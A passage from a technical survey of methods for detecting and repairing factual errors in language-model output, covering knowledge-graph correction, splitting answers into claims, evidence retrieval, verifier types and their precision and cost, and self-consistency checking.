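REM also depends heavily on its training data. When rewriting replies from FoCus, a version trained on Wizard of Wikipedia scored only 0.03, while one trained on FoCus scored 0.84. Jang and colleagues attribute the low score to the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. An earlier study had found that only about 24% of those replies were fully supported by their source. OpenDialKG had caused a similar problem for Neural Path Hunter's critic.

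The evaluation has two of the same weaknesses as the original. DAE is used both to select the replies to rewrite and to measure the improvement, as the critic was in the original. Human judges preferred the rewritten replies in most cases, but they compared only replies that had scored below the threshold.

Ji and colleagues avoided editing. Their chatbot writes several candidate replies, and a second model selects the one that best fits a path through the graph. This avoids phrases like "married to United Kingdom", which come from filling a gap badly, but it cannot help when every candidate is wrong. The selection step only slightly raised the share of replies that judges found faithful, from 80.67% to 81.67%. Most of the chatbot's advantage came from using the graph while writing.

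### Checking statements and going back again

*Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced KGR, which corrects whole statements in answers to factual questions, using Wikidata as the source. In the paper's example, someone asks for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father. The draft correctly names Nicolas Chopin but says he was born on June 17, 1771. KGR looks up Nicolas Chopin, whose name is not in the question, and finds April 15, 1771.

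KGR can also repeat the repair, which is useful when one correction makes another statement false. In one example, the question is which region has as its capital the city where Alex Shevelev died. The draft says he died in Moscow, "the capital of the Central Federal District". The first round changes Moscow to Rome. The second sentence, which was correct about Moscow, now describes Rome as the capital of a Russian district, so a second round changes the district to Lazio.

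Guan and colleagues scored final answers against known correct ones, so the scores did not depend on KGR's own checks. With KGR, ChatGPT's exact matches rose from 42.9% to 53.1% on Mintaka, a set of complex questions, and from 18.4% to 32.7% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. They used only 50 questions from each dataset, so one question changes the result by about 2 points. Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step, without KGR, also gave 53.1% on Mintaka.

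Most of KGR's failures came from choosing which entities to look up and which of the retrieved facts to use. In a separate test of the first step, the language model found 60% of the relevant entities, and fewer than half of those it selected were relevant. A common word such as "apple" could bring in many useless triples. KGR searches beyond the small neighbourhood that caused Neural Path Hunter to fail in the Jay Asher case, but it has much more material to search through.

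Other methods check the relation between two names, which Neural Path Hunter never did directly. GraphEval, as *KG-Guard* describes it, turns a generated text into triples and tests each of them against a source document. A triple includes the relation, so the test can reject a sentence that joins two real names in the wrong way. *RelCheck* (2026) addresses a similar gap in the correction of image descriptions. An earlier system, Woodpecker, checks the objects in a picture and their attributes but does not record how the objects relate to each other. RelCheck adds geometric information and a scene graph, which stores those relations.

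The original idea of filling gaps from a graph is also still used for a narrower task. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes PGMR, in which a language model writes a database query and a search of the graph supplies the identifiers. The task suits the method well because an identifier is either right or wrong, and the rest of the query can stay as it is.

### A checker trained on real errors

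KG-Guard removes two further limits. It is trained on wrong answers that a language model gave, so it does not depend on artificially damaged examples. Its labels come from known correct answers, and the repaired results are measured against those same answers instead of the checker's own judgments.

KG-Guard's F1 scores on three sets of questions were 82.0, 87.4 and 84.3. These scores are not directly comparable, because a rule that flags every answer scores 83.5 on the third set, PUGG, where most answers are wrong, but only 65.9 on the first, WebQSP. KG-Guard's advantage is clearest on WebQSP. On that set, the language model GPT-5-mini, acting as the verifier, had a precision of 85.3% but a recall of 45.3%, which made it even more cautious than Neural Path Hunter's critic.

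When the answering model received the flags and tried again, the F1 score of its answers rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points. After the maximum of five rounds, the detector still flagged at least one entity in a substantial share of the answers.

Despite these gains, KG-Guard is less flexible than Neural Path Hunter, which isn't tied to particular models. The researchers trained a separate KG-Guard detector for each combination of answering model and search method, because each combination produces different errors. The method would also need another step to handle the prose of an ordinary chatbot reply.

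KG-Guard shares one limit with the original. If the search leaves the right entity out of the subgraph, as in the Jay Asher example, the answering model can't choose the correct answer, however many times KG-Guard flags the wrong one. Searching the graph again between rounds might help, but the researchers leave that for future work.

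## Splitting an answer into claims and finding evidence for each

Neural Path Hunter needed little splitting because it treated each name in a reply as a claim. An ordinary answer also contains dates, amounts, causes and comparisons, often several in one sentence. A checker has to split that prose into separate statements before it can search for evidence, and someone has to choose which sources to search.

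### Atomic facts

Much of the later work on splitting builds on a method for scoring biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems, including ChatGPT, to write about 183 people. They divided the results into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A language model made the first split and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then looked for each fact in Wikipedia. The score for one text is the share of its facts that the source supports:

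FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts

The museum answer, with one supported claim out of three, would score 33%. ChatGPT averaged 58% in 2023. Its sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Marking a whole sentence as either supported or unsupported would therefore often have been partly wrong.

FActScore's method of splitting text into claims suited biographies better than other text. *VERISCORE* (2024) points out that FActScore leaves pronouns in place, so a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty yields the claim "His notable film credits include The Game." FActScore also extracts every statement, including those that no source could confirm or refute.

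### Making each claim stand alone

A claim with an unresolved pronoun makes a poor search query. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about Mount Rainier whose second sentence begins "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes". The paper's system therefore has the language model write out the subject of every sentence as it splits the answer, then searches with the claims themselves. RARR, an earlier system, searches with questions generated from the answer. In this example, one question was about the mountain's height, which was irrelevant to the answer.

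The splitter must also preserve errors in the answer. *FactReasoner* (2025) prompts the splitting model to replace pronouns with names, but to add nothing and to keep any factually incorrect information. Otherwise, if the answer says "Thomas Marsh designed the building" when Ellen Marsh did, the model might correct the name in the claim. The verifier would then pass the claim, and the error would stay in the answer.

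Recent models rarely make such mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. Only one claim misstated the original text, and 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense.

Missing scope is harder to spot, because the claim can look complete. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare, and the checker would flag a correct sentence.

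They turned this idea into a test in which a model writes a second version of each claim with as much context as possible. The checker searches for evidence on each version separately and compares the verdicts. If they differ, the missing context mattered. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the splitting method. In roughly another 8% to 10% of cases, the evidence supported the short claim but not the full one. One of their examples is the claim that a man named Miller "has been described as an architect". The original sentence called him the architect of an immigration policy, but a search could find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the checker would then reach the right verdict from evidence about the wrong person.

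### Leaving out opinions and advice

Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, uses a language model to process each sentence in three stages. The first stage, selection, drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable and removes opinions from sentences that also contain verifiable content. The second looks for ambiguity. If readers would probably agree on one meaning, given the question and the nearby text, the model writes that meaning out; otherwise, Claimify drops the whole sentence. The last stage splits what remains into claims and puts any inferred context in square brackets to show readers what came from outside the sentence.

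Advice can be difficult to recognise from one line. In a bulleted list, "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be a recommendation, which nobody can verify, or a report of what a company has done. The introduction to the list usually shows which it is, but a splitter that receives only a few preceding sentences may not have the introduction in its input.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Human annotators had marked which sentences contained a factual claim, and 63% of them did. The figures are percentages:

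| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Factual sentences kept | Other sentences left out | Factual details covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 93.9 | 88.3 | 87.6 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 99.6 | 2.7 | 92.2 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 99.5 | 6.5 | 87.4 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 67.8 | 97.9 | 56.1 |

DnD and SAFE extract claims from almost everything, including opinions. VeriScore is selective, but its claims cover little more than half of the factual details. Missing details is the worse fault for a checker, because no verifier can flag an error in text that the splitter has dropped. The ambiguous sentences that Claimify sets aside also go unverified, so they need a label or a human reader.

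### One passage split well and badly

Suppose that a model adds this (invented) passage about the museum:

> The Harwick Museum closed its east wing in 2019 after a flood and reopened it two years later. It is the best place in town to see local pottery, and residents get in free on Sundays.

A good split produces five claims:

1. The Harwick Museum closed its east wing in 2019.
2. The closure of the Harwick Museum's east wing in 2019 followed a flood.
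3. The Harwick Museum reopened its east wing in 2021.
4. The Harwick Museum displays local pottery.
5. Residents [of the town] get into the Harwick Museum free on Sundays.

"The best place in town" is an opinion, so it disappears, but the fact behind it remains as the fourth claim. A bad split of the same passage could include any of these:

| Claim | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| It reopened two years later. | The search has neither a name nor a date to work with. |
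| The Harwick Museum closed in 2019. | Without "east wing", proof that the museum was open that year causes a false alarm. |
| There was a flood. | Almost any flood would support it. |
| Entry to the Harwick Museum is free. | A price list contradicts it, although the original sentence may be right. |
| The museum closed its east wing in 2019 after a flood and reopened it two years later. | Good evidence for the closure may carry a wrong reopening date past the verifier. |

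### How finely to cut

There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, but that the splitting could continue as far as "California exists". Each additional claim requires another search and another judgement, and adds another chance of a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, a correct sentence split into four claims passes without a flag only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

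Splitting an answer into very small claims also removes the connections between facts. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They rewrote each summary with the same events in a different order, which changed the story. In one example, a man is violent before his partner leaves him and goes out with someone else. The reordered version makes the outing look like the cause of the violence.

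FActScore was barely better than chance at distinguishing accurate summaries from reordered ones, scoring 50.5 where chance is 50. This is unsurprising, since it checks each fact alone. The same model, GPT-4o mini, scored 64.2 when it judged each summary as a whole. Newer models may do better on whole texts, but a better verifier won't help if splitting the text has already removed the order of events. Zheng and colleagues checked the sequence of events as well as the facts, which beat the earlier fact-by-fact methods by more than 8 points.

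*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in an error analysis that the model tended to accept an unsplit claim with several parts even when the evidence supported only some of them.

Evidence that splitting makes verdicts more accurate is mixed, despite its popularity. *QuanTemp* (2024) found a large benefit on claims about numbers, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting such claims into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions drifted to side issues. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's verdicts, had mixed effects on smaller checkers, and multiplied the cost by two to four. Rigid schemes do worst. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tested one that forces every claim into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how), and accuracy fell by as much as 27.6 points compared with checking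 the whole claim, because short claims do not have six parts. The worst loss was 7.4 points with a scheme that made only as many pieces as the claim contained.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer the best explanation of these mixed results in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had annotators mark the sentences in news articles relevant to each. They then compared three ways of presenting the material to a language model. F1 for the verdict on the whole rumour was 0.564 without splitting. It was 0.587 when the model received the smaller claims with all the evidence repeated after each, a gain too small to be statistically reliable, and 0.627 when each claim was paired with its own evidence.

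That last figure is a best case, because the model also received the correct verdict on every smaller claim. Without those verdicts, F1 with matched evidence was only 0.549, slightly worse than not splitting at all. When Akhter and colleagues used a model's predicted verdicts instead, F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence but only 0.434 with repeated evidence. Wrong verdicts on the smaller claims led to errors on the whole claim, much more so when the model had to find the relevant sentences itself.

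It therefore makes sense for a checker to split a text only as far as each piece can have its own evidence. Splitting can also show which part of a statement is wrong, which is necessary for repairing it. These experiments do not measure that benefit, because they test only whether the verdict on the whole statement is right.

### Choosing a source

The choice of source limits everything that follows, because a checker can only find what the source contains. The main options differ roughly as follows:

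| Source | Coverage | Freshness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | Only the entities and relations that someone has entered | As of its last update | Usually good for what it contains, but with many gaps |
| Supplied documents | Only the matter in hand | As current as the documents | The user's responsibility |
| Fixed expert collection | Deep, in one field | Falls behind between editions | High, if experts maintain it |
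| Open web | Widest | Often within hours | Very uneven |
| Image | Only what is visible | The moment of the picture | Direct evidence, but software can misread it |

A summary of a contract should be checked against the contract, even if the web has more about the companies involved. A medical answer may need clinical guidelines, and a list of references needs bibliographic records. For a general question, the web or an encyclopedia is often the only source available.

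Even a good general source has errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported. In one case, a Wikipedia table listed one award for a film director's debut, but the text of the article mentioned several.

### Checking a description against an image

An image contains no sentences to retrieve, so a checker first has to produce statements about it. Woodpecker, the system that *RelCheck* extends, uses a language model to pick out the objects that a description mentions and write questions about them, such as how many there are or what colour they are. An object detector finds and counts the objects, and a second model answers the questions about their appearance. Another model turns the answers into plain statements, which serve as the evidence for correcting the description.

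If the description says a cat is "holding" a hat that is actually on its head, these statements confirm the cat, the hat and the hat's colour but miss the error. RelCheck's scene graph reveals the error because it contains the triple (cat, wearing, hat). The geometric information comes from the boxes that the detector draws around objects. These boxes are reliable for left and right but not for "behind" or "in front of", because they are flat, so the correcting model is told to ignore them in those cases.

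RelCheck scored 630 out of 800 across four kinds of questions about images, compared with 585 for a rebuilt version of Woodpecker. Most of the gain came from questions about position. Each image had two opposite questions of this kind, and the share of images with both answered correctly rose from 36.7% to 60.0%. RelCheck also used a stronger model to write the corrections, but a separate comparison showed this did not account for the whole gain.

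Another of its tests asked whether an object was in a picture, and the uncorrected model, LLaVA, tended to answer yes. On the hardest set of questions, checking raised accuracy from 62.2% to 81.4%, but it also made some correct answers wrong. LLaVA had answered yes for about 98 of every 100 objects that were in the pictures, and the corrected version did so for about 80, probably because the detector missed some of them.

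### Searching more than once

Searching a large collection of text raises a different problem, because the evidence may exist but use different words from the claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that this mismatch was the main cause of failure on a set of informal claims about the climate, whose slang and hashtags share few words with scientific articles.

Many systems therefore combine two kinds of search. One ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, and the other by similarity of meaning. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, merged the two lists by giving each passage a score:

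score = sum over the lists of 1 ÷ (60 + rank)

The formula favours passages that rank high in both lists. Ranks start at zero, so a passage that is first in one list and fifth in the other scores 1/60 + 1/64, or about 0.032, while a passage that is first in one list and absent from the other scores about 0.017. Another model then reorders the results, and at most eight passages go to the verifier.

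A single search can still fail when one piece of evidence is needed to find the next. Pavlíček and colleagues give the invented example of a claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it requires three passages, which state that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. Nobody would know to search for Alder before reading the second passage.

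SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches repeatedly for evidence about each claim. As Metropolitansky and Larson describe it, a language model writes a Google query for a claim, reads the results and refines the query, five times in all. The top three results of each query become the evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson adopted SAFE's prompt for judging the evidence because its verdicts had agreed strongly with those of human annotators. That result did much to make repeated searching popular, but it does not show that the extra searches improved the verdicts.

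In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues used one model to check 293 claims, first against small collections that contained only the passages human annotators had chosen, then against full collections, including about twenty million passages from Wikipedia. They compared a single search with methods that searched again when something seemed to be missing, and with an agent that chose its own searches.

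With the small stores, one search retrieved all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The more elaborate methods called the model two to nine times as often and did not consistently improve the results. The single-search system wrongly reported that it had too little information in 34 cases, but in 33 of them the verifier already had all the evidence, so more searching could not have helped.

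Finding evidence became the harder part with the full collections. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the repeated-search methods recovered the loss. In a later run under steadier conditions, the simplest of them gained one to four points. The model had only 9 billion parameters, and a leading model might use the extra searches better. Still, the result suggests that more searching may not improve checking. Pavlíček and colleagues also review an earlier study in which accuracy stopped rising after about three searches.

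### When the evidence is missing, old or divided

When a search finds no evidence for a claim, the claim may be false, but it may also be true and absent from the source, or present in a passage that the search missed. *LLMpedia* (2026) requires its verifier to count a claim as refuted only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with it. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verifier must label it "insufficient". Without this rule, a model tends to mistake missing evidence for refutation and labels too many claims as false.

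A short notice that omits visitor numbers is not evidence against the museum's figure of 40,000. An omission is stronger evidence against a claim when the source should contain the fact. Min and colleagues' annotators rejected the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the other. This is reasonable but risky, because the fact may be recorded elsewhere. Of the 30 facts labelled unsupported that Min and colleagues re-examined, three were annotators' mistakes, typically because the information was not on the person's own page. One man's job at a newspaper, for example, appeared only on the newspaper's page.

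Old evidence can seem to contradict a claim when it is only about a different time. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tells its verifier that a figure for one year does not by itself refute a claim about another year. The verifier can apply this rule only if it has the dates of both the claim and the evidence, so the splitter must not drop a phrase like "in 2019" from the claim.

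Sources of evidence can also conflict. FActScore assumes that its source does not contradict itself, which is roughly true of Wikipedia biographies but clearly not of the web. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives its verifier a separate verdict for such cases. The verdict covers claims that are only partly supported and claims that are literally true but omit something important, such as the fact that a record low is only seasonal. Models use this verdict, and "not enough information", less often than they should. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in a recent competition on real-world claims scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either category.

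*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives an AI agent guides based on how professional fact-checkers handle conflicting evidence. The guides rank sources in four tiers of reliability, give criteria for deciding whether two sources are independent, and require the agent to search for evidence against a claim before reaching a verdict.

### Relying on one search channel

Search bias becomes more serious when a repair step uses the results to edit the text. If an out-of-date page ranks first, the repair step may replace a correct name with a predecessor's and cite that page as support.

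For this reason, Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, argue for using several sources of evidence. Their system collects evidence for each claim from the first 2,000 characters of the original article, three Wikipedia introductions and five web search results. Two models from different companies rate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, and the system rewrites the claim only if the average rating is above 0.5.

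The argument is sound, but the experiment gives it little support. On 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a planted error, the average factuality score rose from 81 to 82. Among the 57, it rose from 67 to 69. The system left the correct summaries unchanged, but also most of the incorrect ones, and it made no edits at all when run with a different model. Xie and Ni compare their result with a score of 60 for a system that searched only Bing, but that figure comes from another paper. They did not run their own system with one channel and then with several, so we don't know how much the extra channels help.

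The human evaluation is hard to interpret. Raters gave the summaries 3.72 out of 5 for factual reliability before the system checked them and 4.08 after. The system changed only a small fraction of the summaries, so those few would have had to improve enormously to raise the average that much.

### Claims less than a day old

Evidence is hardest to find for new claims, because little of it exists and it keeps changing. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) presents RealTiCheck, a system for checking such claims. It searches the web, uses language models to assess what it finds, and decides whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim. It is designed to check possible misinformation rather than chatbot answers, but the search problem is the same.

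Filtering the evidence improved the system's F1, averaged over its verdicts, on existing test sets. Using only mainstream news raised it by 5.9%, discarding irrelevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. The larger gain from discarding irrelevant documents suggests that many web search results are irrelevant rather than unreliable.

Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers for a six-day study of 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old. The fact-checkers judged each claim on the evidence available at the time, and the study compared their verdicts with the system's. A simple majority vote among the documents often did worse than a threshold chosen for the purpose. With the threshold at 75%, the fact-checkers agreed that 88% of the claims RealTiCheck passed were supported. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance between passing too many claims and too few, with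 an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. A newsroom could use the strict setting for routine work and a looser one during an election, when missing a claim is more serious.

F1 reached 0.87 on the claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous. Some of the system's remaining disagreements with them were therefore over claims on which the fact-checkers disagreed with one another, given the same few hours of evidence.

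## Judging whether the evidence supports a claim

Once a checker has a claim and a passage, it must decide whether the passage supports the claim. Matching words is not enough. For example, the museum's notice contains every word of "Thomas Marsh designed the building", but it names Ellen Marsh as the designer and Thomas as the person who paid. Four kinds of verifier can make a finer judgement: entailment models, small models trained for checking, detectors that mark individual words, and large models that follow a written instruction.

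### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives the pair one of three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" if neither is the case. A checker uses the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. In the museum example, a good model would label the opening date as entailment, the claim about Thomas as contradiction and the visitor figure as neutral.

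Researchers train these models on large collections of labelled text pairs, such as MNLI and ANLI. These pairs prepare a model poorly for claims that combine several facts, each supported by a different part of a document. *MiniCheck* tested such models on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets in which people judged whether documents supported statements, most of them written by language models. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the verifier passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing gives 50%. A model trained on 163,000 ANLI examples scored 61.4%. AlignScore, the best of the earlier specialised checkers, was trained on 4.7 million examples and scored 70.4%.

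### Why "contradicted" and "not supported" are separate verdicts

Many verifiers merge "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single verdict, "unsupported". MiniCheck does this because contradictions are rare in its benchmark. This is reasonable for scoring a verifier, but repair depends on the difference, because a source that contradicts a claim often contains the correct information, as the notice does for the designer's name. A repair step that treats every unsupported claim as contradicted may insert a "correction" without evidence.

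In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 texts that six language models had written from supplied material, and had people mark the unsupported words. Some of the texts described restaurants and bars from database records. One common mistake among the models was to treat a blank field as "no", so a missing entry for outdoor seating, for example, could become a statement that there was none. The record supports neither answer. A verifier with only two verdicts can flag that sentence, but it can't indicate to the repair step that the answer is unknown.

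The annotators labeled contradictions of the source separately from additions that the source didn't support. The additions were far more common, especially in answers to questions. Some of them may be true. The annotators still marked these as hallucinations, but gave them an extra label so that users with looser requirements could accept them.

A verifier can also keep two scores. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, give each claim in a description of an image, recording or video a support score s and a conflict score c, then combine them:

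risk = (1 − s) + λ × c

The weight λ sets how much a conflict adds to the risk. In an example with invented scores, λ is 1. The claim about Thomas closely resembles the notice but conflicts with it, so s is 0.6, c is 0.8 and the risk is 1.2. The visitor figure has an s of 0.1 and a c of 0, so its risk is 0.9. The system would repair the claim about Thomas first, even though it resembles the source more closely than the visitor figure does.

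### Small models trained for checking

MiniCheck takes a document and a sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means "supported". If there are several documents, the sentence counts as supported when at least one of them supports it.

Real errors with human labels are expensive to collect, so the MiniCheck researchers had GPT-4 write much of the training data. One method starts from a claim and builds a document around it. In an invented example, the claim is that the museum opened in 1931, and GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination: "The museum opened in the year the bridge was finished" and "The bridge was finished in 1931." GPT-4 then writes one document that contains both facts and another that leaves one out. Only the first supports the claim, though the two look much alike. To tell such documents apart, a model has to combine information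 from several sentences instead of looking for one that resembles the claim.

The other method starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarises a part of it in one sentence, the researchers delete sentences from that part one at a time, and the label changes when a deleted sentence was needed. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, to which the researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI. These are the results on LLM-AggreFact, with the cost of checking its 13,000 test claims:

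| Verifier | Type | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 trained on ANLI | Entailment | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| AlignScore | Specialised checker | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | Specialised checker | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | Large model with a prompt | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Large model with a prompt | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | Large model with a prompt | 75.3% | $107 |

The first and third rows both use Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters, so the 13-point gain came from better training data, with about a fifth as many examples. The difference in cost matters because even a short text can require many checks. A FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, and comparing each with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks.

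These scores date from 2024, and the large models in the table are long out of date. The averages also hide wide differences between datasets. MiniCheck scored 86.2% on a dataset named Reveal but 59.0% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on ExpertQA, and no verifier in the comparison scored above 60% on it.

MiniCheck scores the whole sentence, so it does not show which part is wrong. It also requires a single document to support the whole claim, which causes problems when the support is spread over several passages, as with the three needed for the claim about Acme's founder. Joining the passages into one input would avoid this problem, but the researchers did not need to do so for their datasets.

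### Marking the unsupported words

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) presents a verifier that locates errors within an answer. The verifier reads the source passages, the question and the answer, then estimates the probability that each token of the answer (a word or part of a word) is unsupported by the source. It joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a marked span. Neural Path Hunter's critic labels words in a similar way, but its training focused on names.

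LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, which contains answers to everyday questions and summaries of news articles as well as the business descriptions. Two people independently marked the hallucinations in each text. They agreed on whether a text contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time, and on the exact words 78.8% of the time. In one example, the source describes the third quartile as separating the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The answer has "highest 75%", and the annotators marked only those two words.

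*LUMINA* (2025), which describes another detector, gives the division of the corpus as 15,090 texts for training and 2,700 for testing. Kovács and Recski compared these results for deciding whether a text contains any hallucination:

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo with a prompt | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 76.9% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
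| LettuceDetect, large version | 80.4% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| RAG-HAT, based on Llama 3 8B | 87.3% | 80.8% | 83.9% |

LettuceDetect has only 396 million parameters and can process 30 to 60 texts a second on one graphics processor. It is much less reliable at finding the exact faulty words than at judging whole texts. Measured by characters, its precision was 64.9% and its recall was 54.0%, falling to 35.5% on news summaries. A repair step that changed only the marked words would therefore leave much of the faulty text in place. The labels may explain part of the low scores, since people also disagreed more about exact words than about whole texts.

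*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still tests on RAGTruth, together with a set of questions about car manuals. LettuceDetect now covers seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic by having a language model write faulty answers with the errors already labelled. The texts in RAGTruth, however, come from 2023 models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer and probably subtler mistakes, and the detectors Niu and colleagues tested caught subtle errors less often than evident ones.

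### Large models with a prompt

A large language model can act as a verifier without special training. Its input is the evidence, the claim and an instruction such as "Does the passage support this statement? Answer yes or no." Changing the rules, for example to allow three verdicts or require reasons, means editing the instruction, whereas a small model would need new training data.

It is hard to predict how readily a prompted model will flag a claim. In the RAGTruth tests, GPT-4-turbo caught nearly every faulty text, but more than half of its flags were wrong. On the business descriptions, it had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%. About 69% of those descriptions in the whole corpus contain a hallucination, so flagging every one would have done about as well. In the KG-Guard tests, by contrast, GPT-5-mini missed more than half of the wrong answers. Anyone who uses a prompted model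 as a verifier needs to measure both false flags and missed errors on their own material, and again after changing the model.

### When unsupported claims are rare

Even a fairly accurate verifier gives mostly false alarms if unsupported claims are rare. Suppose that a checker examines 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. It catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

- 80% of 50 is 40 correct flags.
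- 10% of 950 is 95 false alarms.
- 40 of the 135 flags are right, a precision of 30%.

This verifier has a balanced accuracy of 85%, about ten points better than GPT-4's average on LLM-AggreFact. The general formula is:

precision = (u × r) ÷ (u × r + (1 − u) × f)

Here u is the share of claims that are unsupported, r is the recall and f is the share of supported claims that the verifier wrongly flags. Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

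| Unsupported claims in 1,000 | Recall | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10% | 135 | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 50 | 80% | 2% | 59 | 68% |
| 500 | 80% | 10% | 450 | 89% |
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 107 | 7% |

Perfect recall barely improves precision, while cutting the false alarm rate to 2% more than doubles it. In the last row, the writing model improves and the verifier stays the same, so there are fewer errors to find and a larger share of the flags is wrong.

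RAGTruth shows the same pattern. Hallucinations are more than twice as common in its business descriptions as in its answers and summaries. LettuceDetect's precision was 90.5% on the descriptions but only 65.9% on answers and 64.0% on summaries. The tasks differ in other ways too, but precision measured where errors are common will overstate the same verifier's precision where they are rare.

The claims that pass the check are still more reliable than the full set. In the example, 865 claims receive no flag and 10 of them are unsupported, so the share of unsupported claims falls from 5% to 1.2%. Whether this improvement justifies 95 false alarms depends on what happens to flagged claims. If a flag triggers an automatic rewrite, the repair step will process 95 supported claims and may introduce errors into some of them.

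A false alarm does much less harm if the system only has to choose another answer. For each of 450 requests, Niu and colleagues took one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and kept one in which their trained Llama 2 detector found no hallucination. The share of chosen answers with a hallucination was 4.8%, compared with 9.8% under random choice, and only two requests had no answer that passed. With two weaker models, the share fell from 52.4% to 19.3%, but 122 requests had no answer that passed.

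### Agreement among repeated answers

All of these verifiers compare a claim with a source. Other methods have the model check itself without a source, which would remove the need to search and would also work on subjects with no good source.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is based on the idea that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while invented details will vary. The method gives the model the same request 20 more times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and compares each sentence of the original answer with the new answers. In the most accurate version, a language model labels each new answer "yes" if it supports the sentence and "no" if it doesn't. The sentence's score is the average of these labels, with "yes" counted as 0 and "no" as 1. If 13 of the 20 new answers fail to support the statement that Thomas Marsh designed the museum, it scores 0.65.

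A version that needs less computation uses an entailment model and weighs only entailment against contradiction, leaving out "neutral". This can make invented details harder to catch, because the other answers used for comparison may not mention them.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. The prompted version scored 93.4 at finding inaccurate sentences, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 87.5. Random guessing would have scored 73.0, because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. A harder test counted only seriously wrong sentences and left out passages that were invented throughout. On that test, the prompted version scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for guessing.

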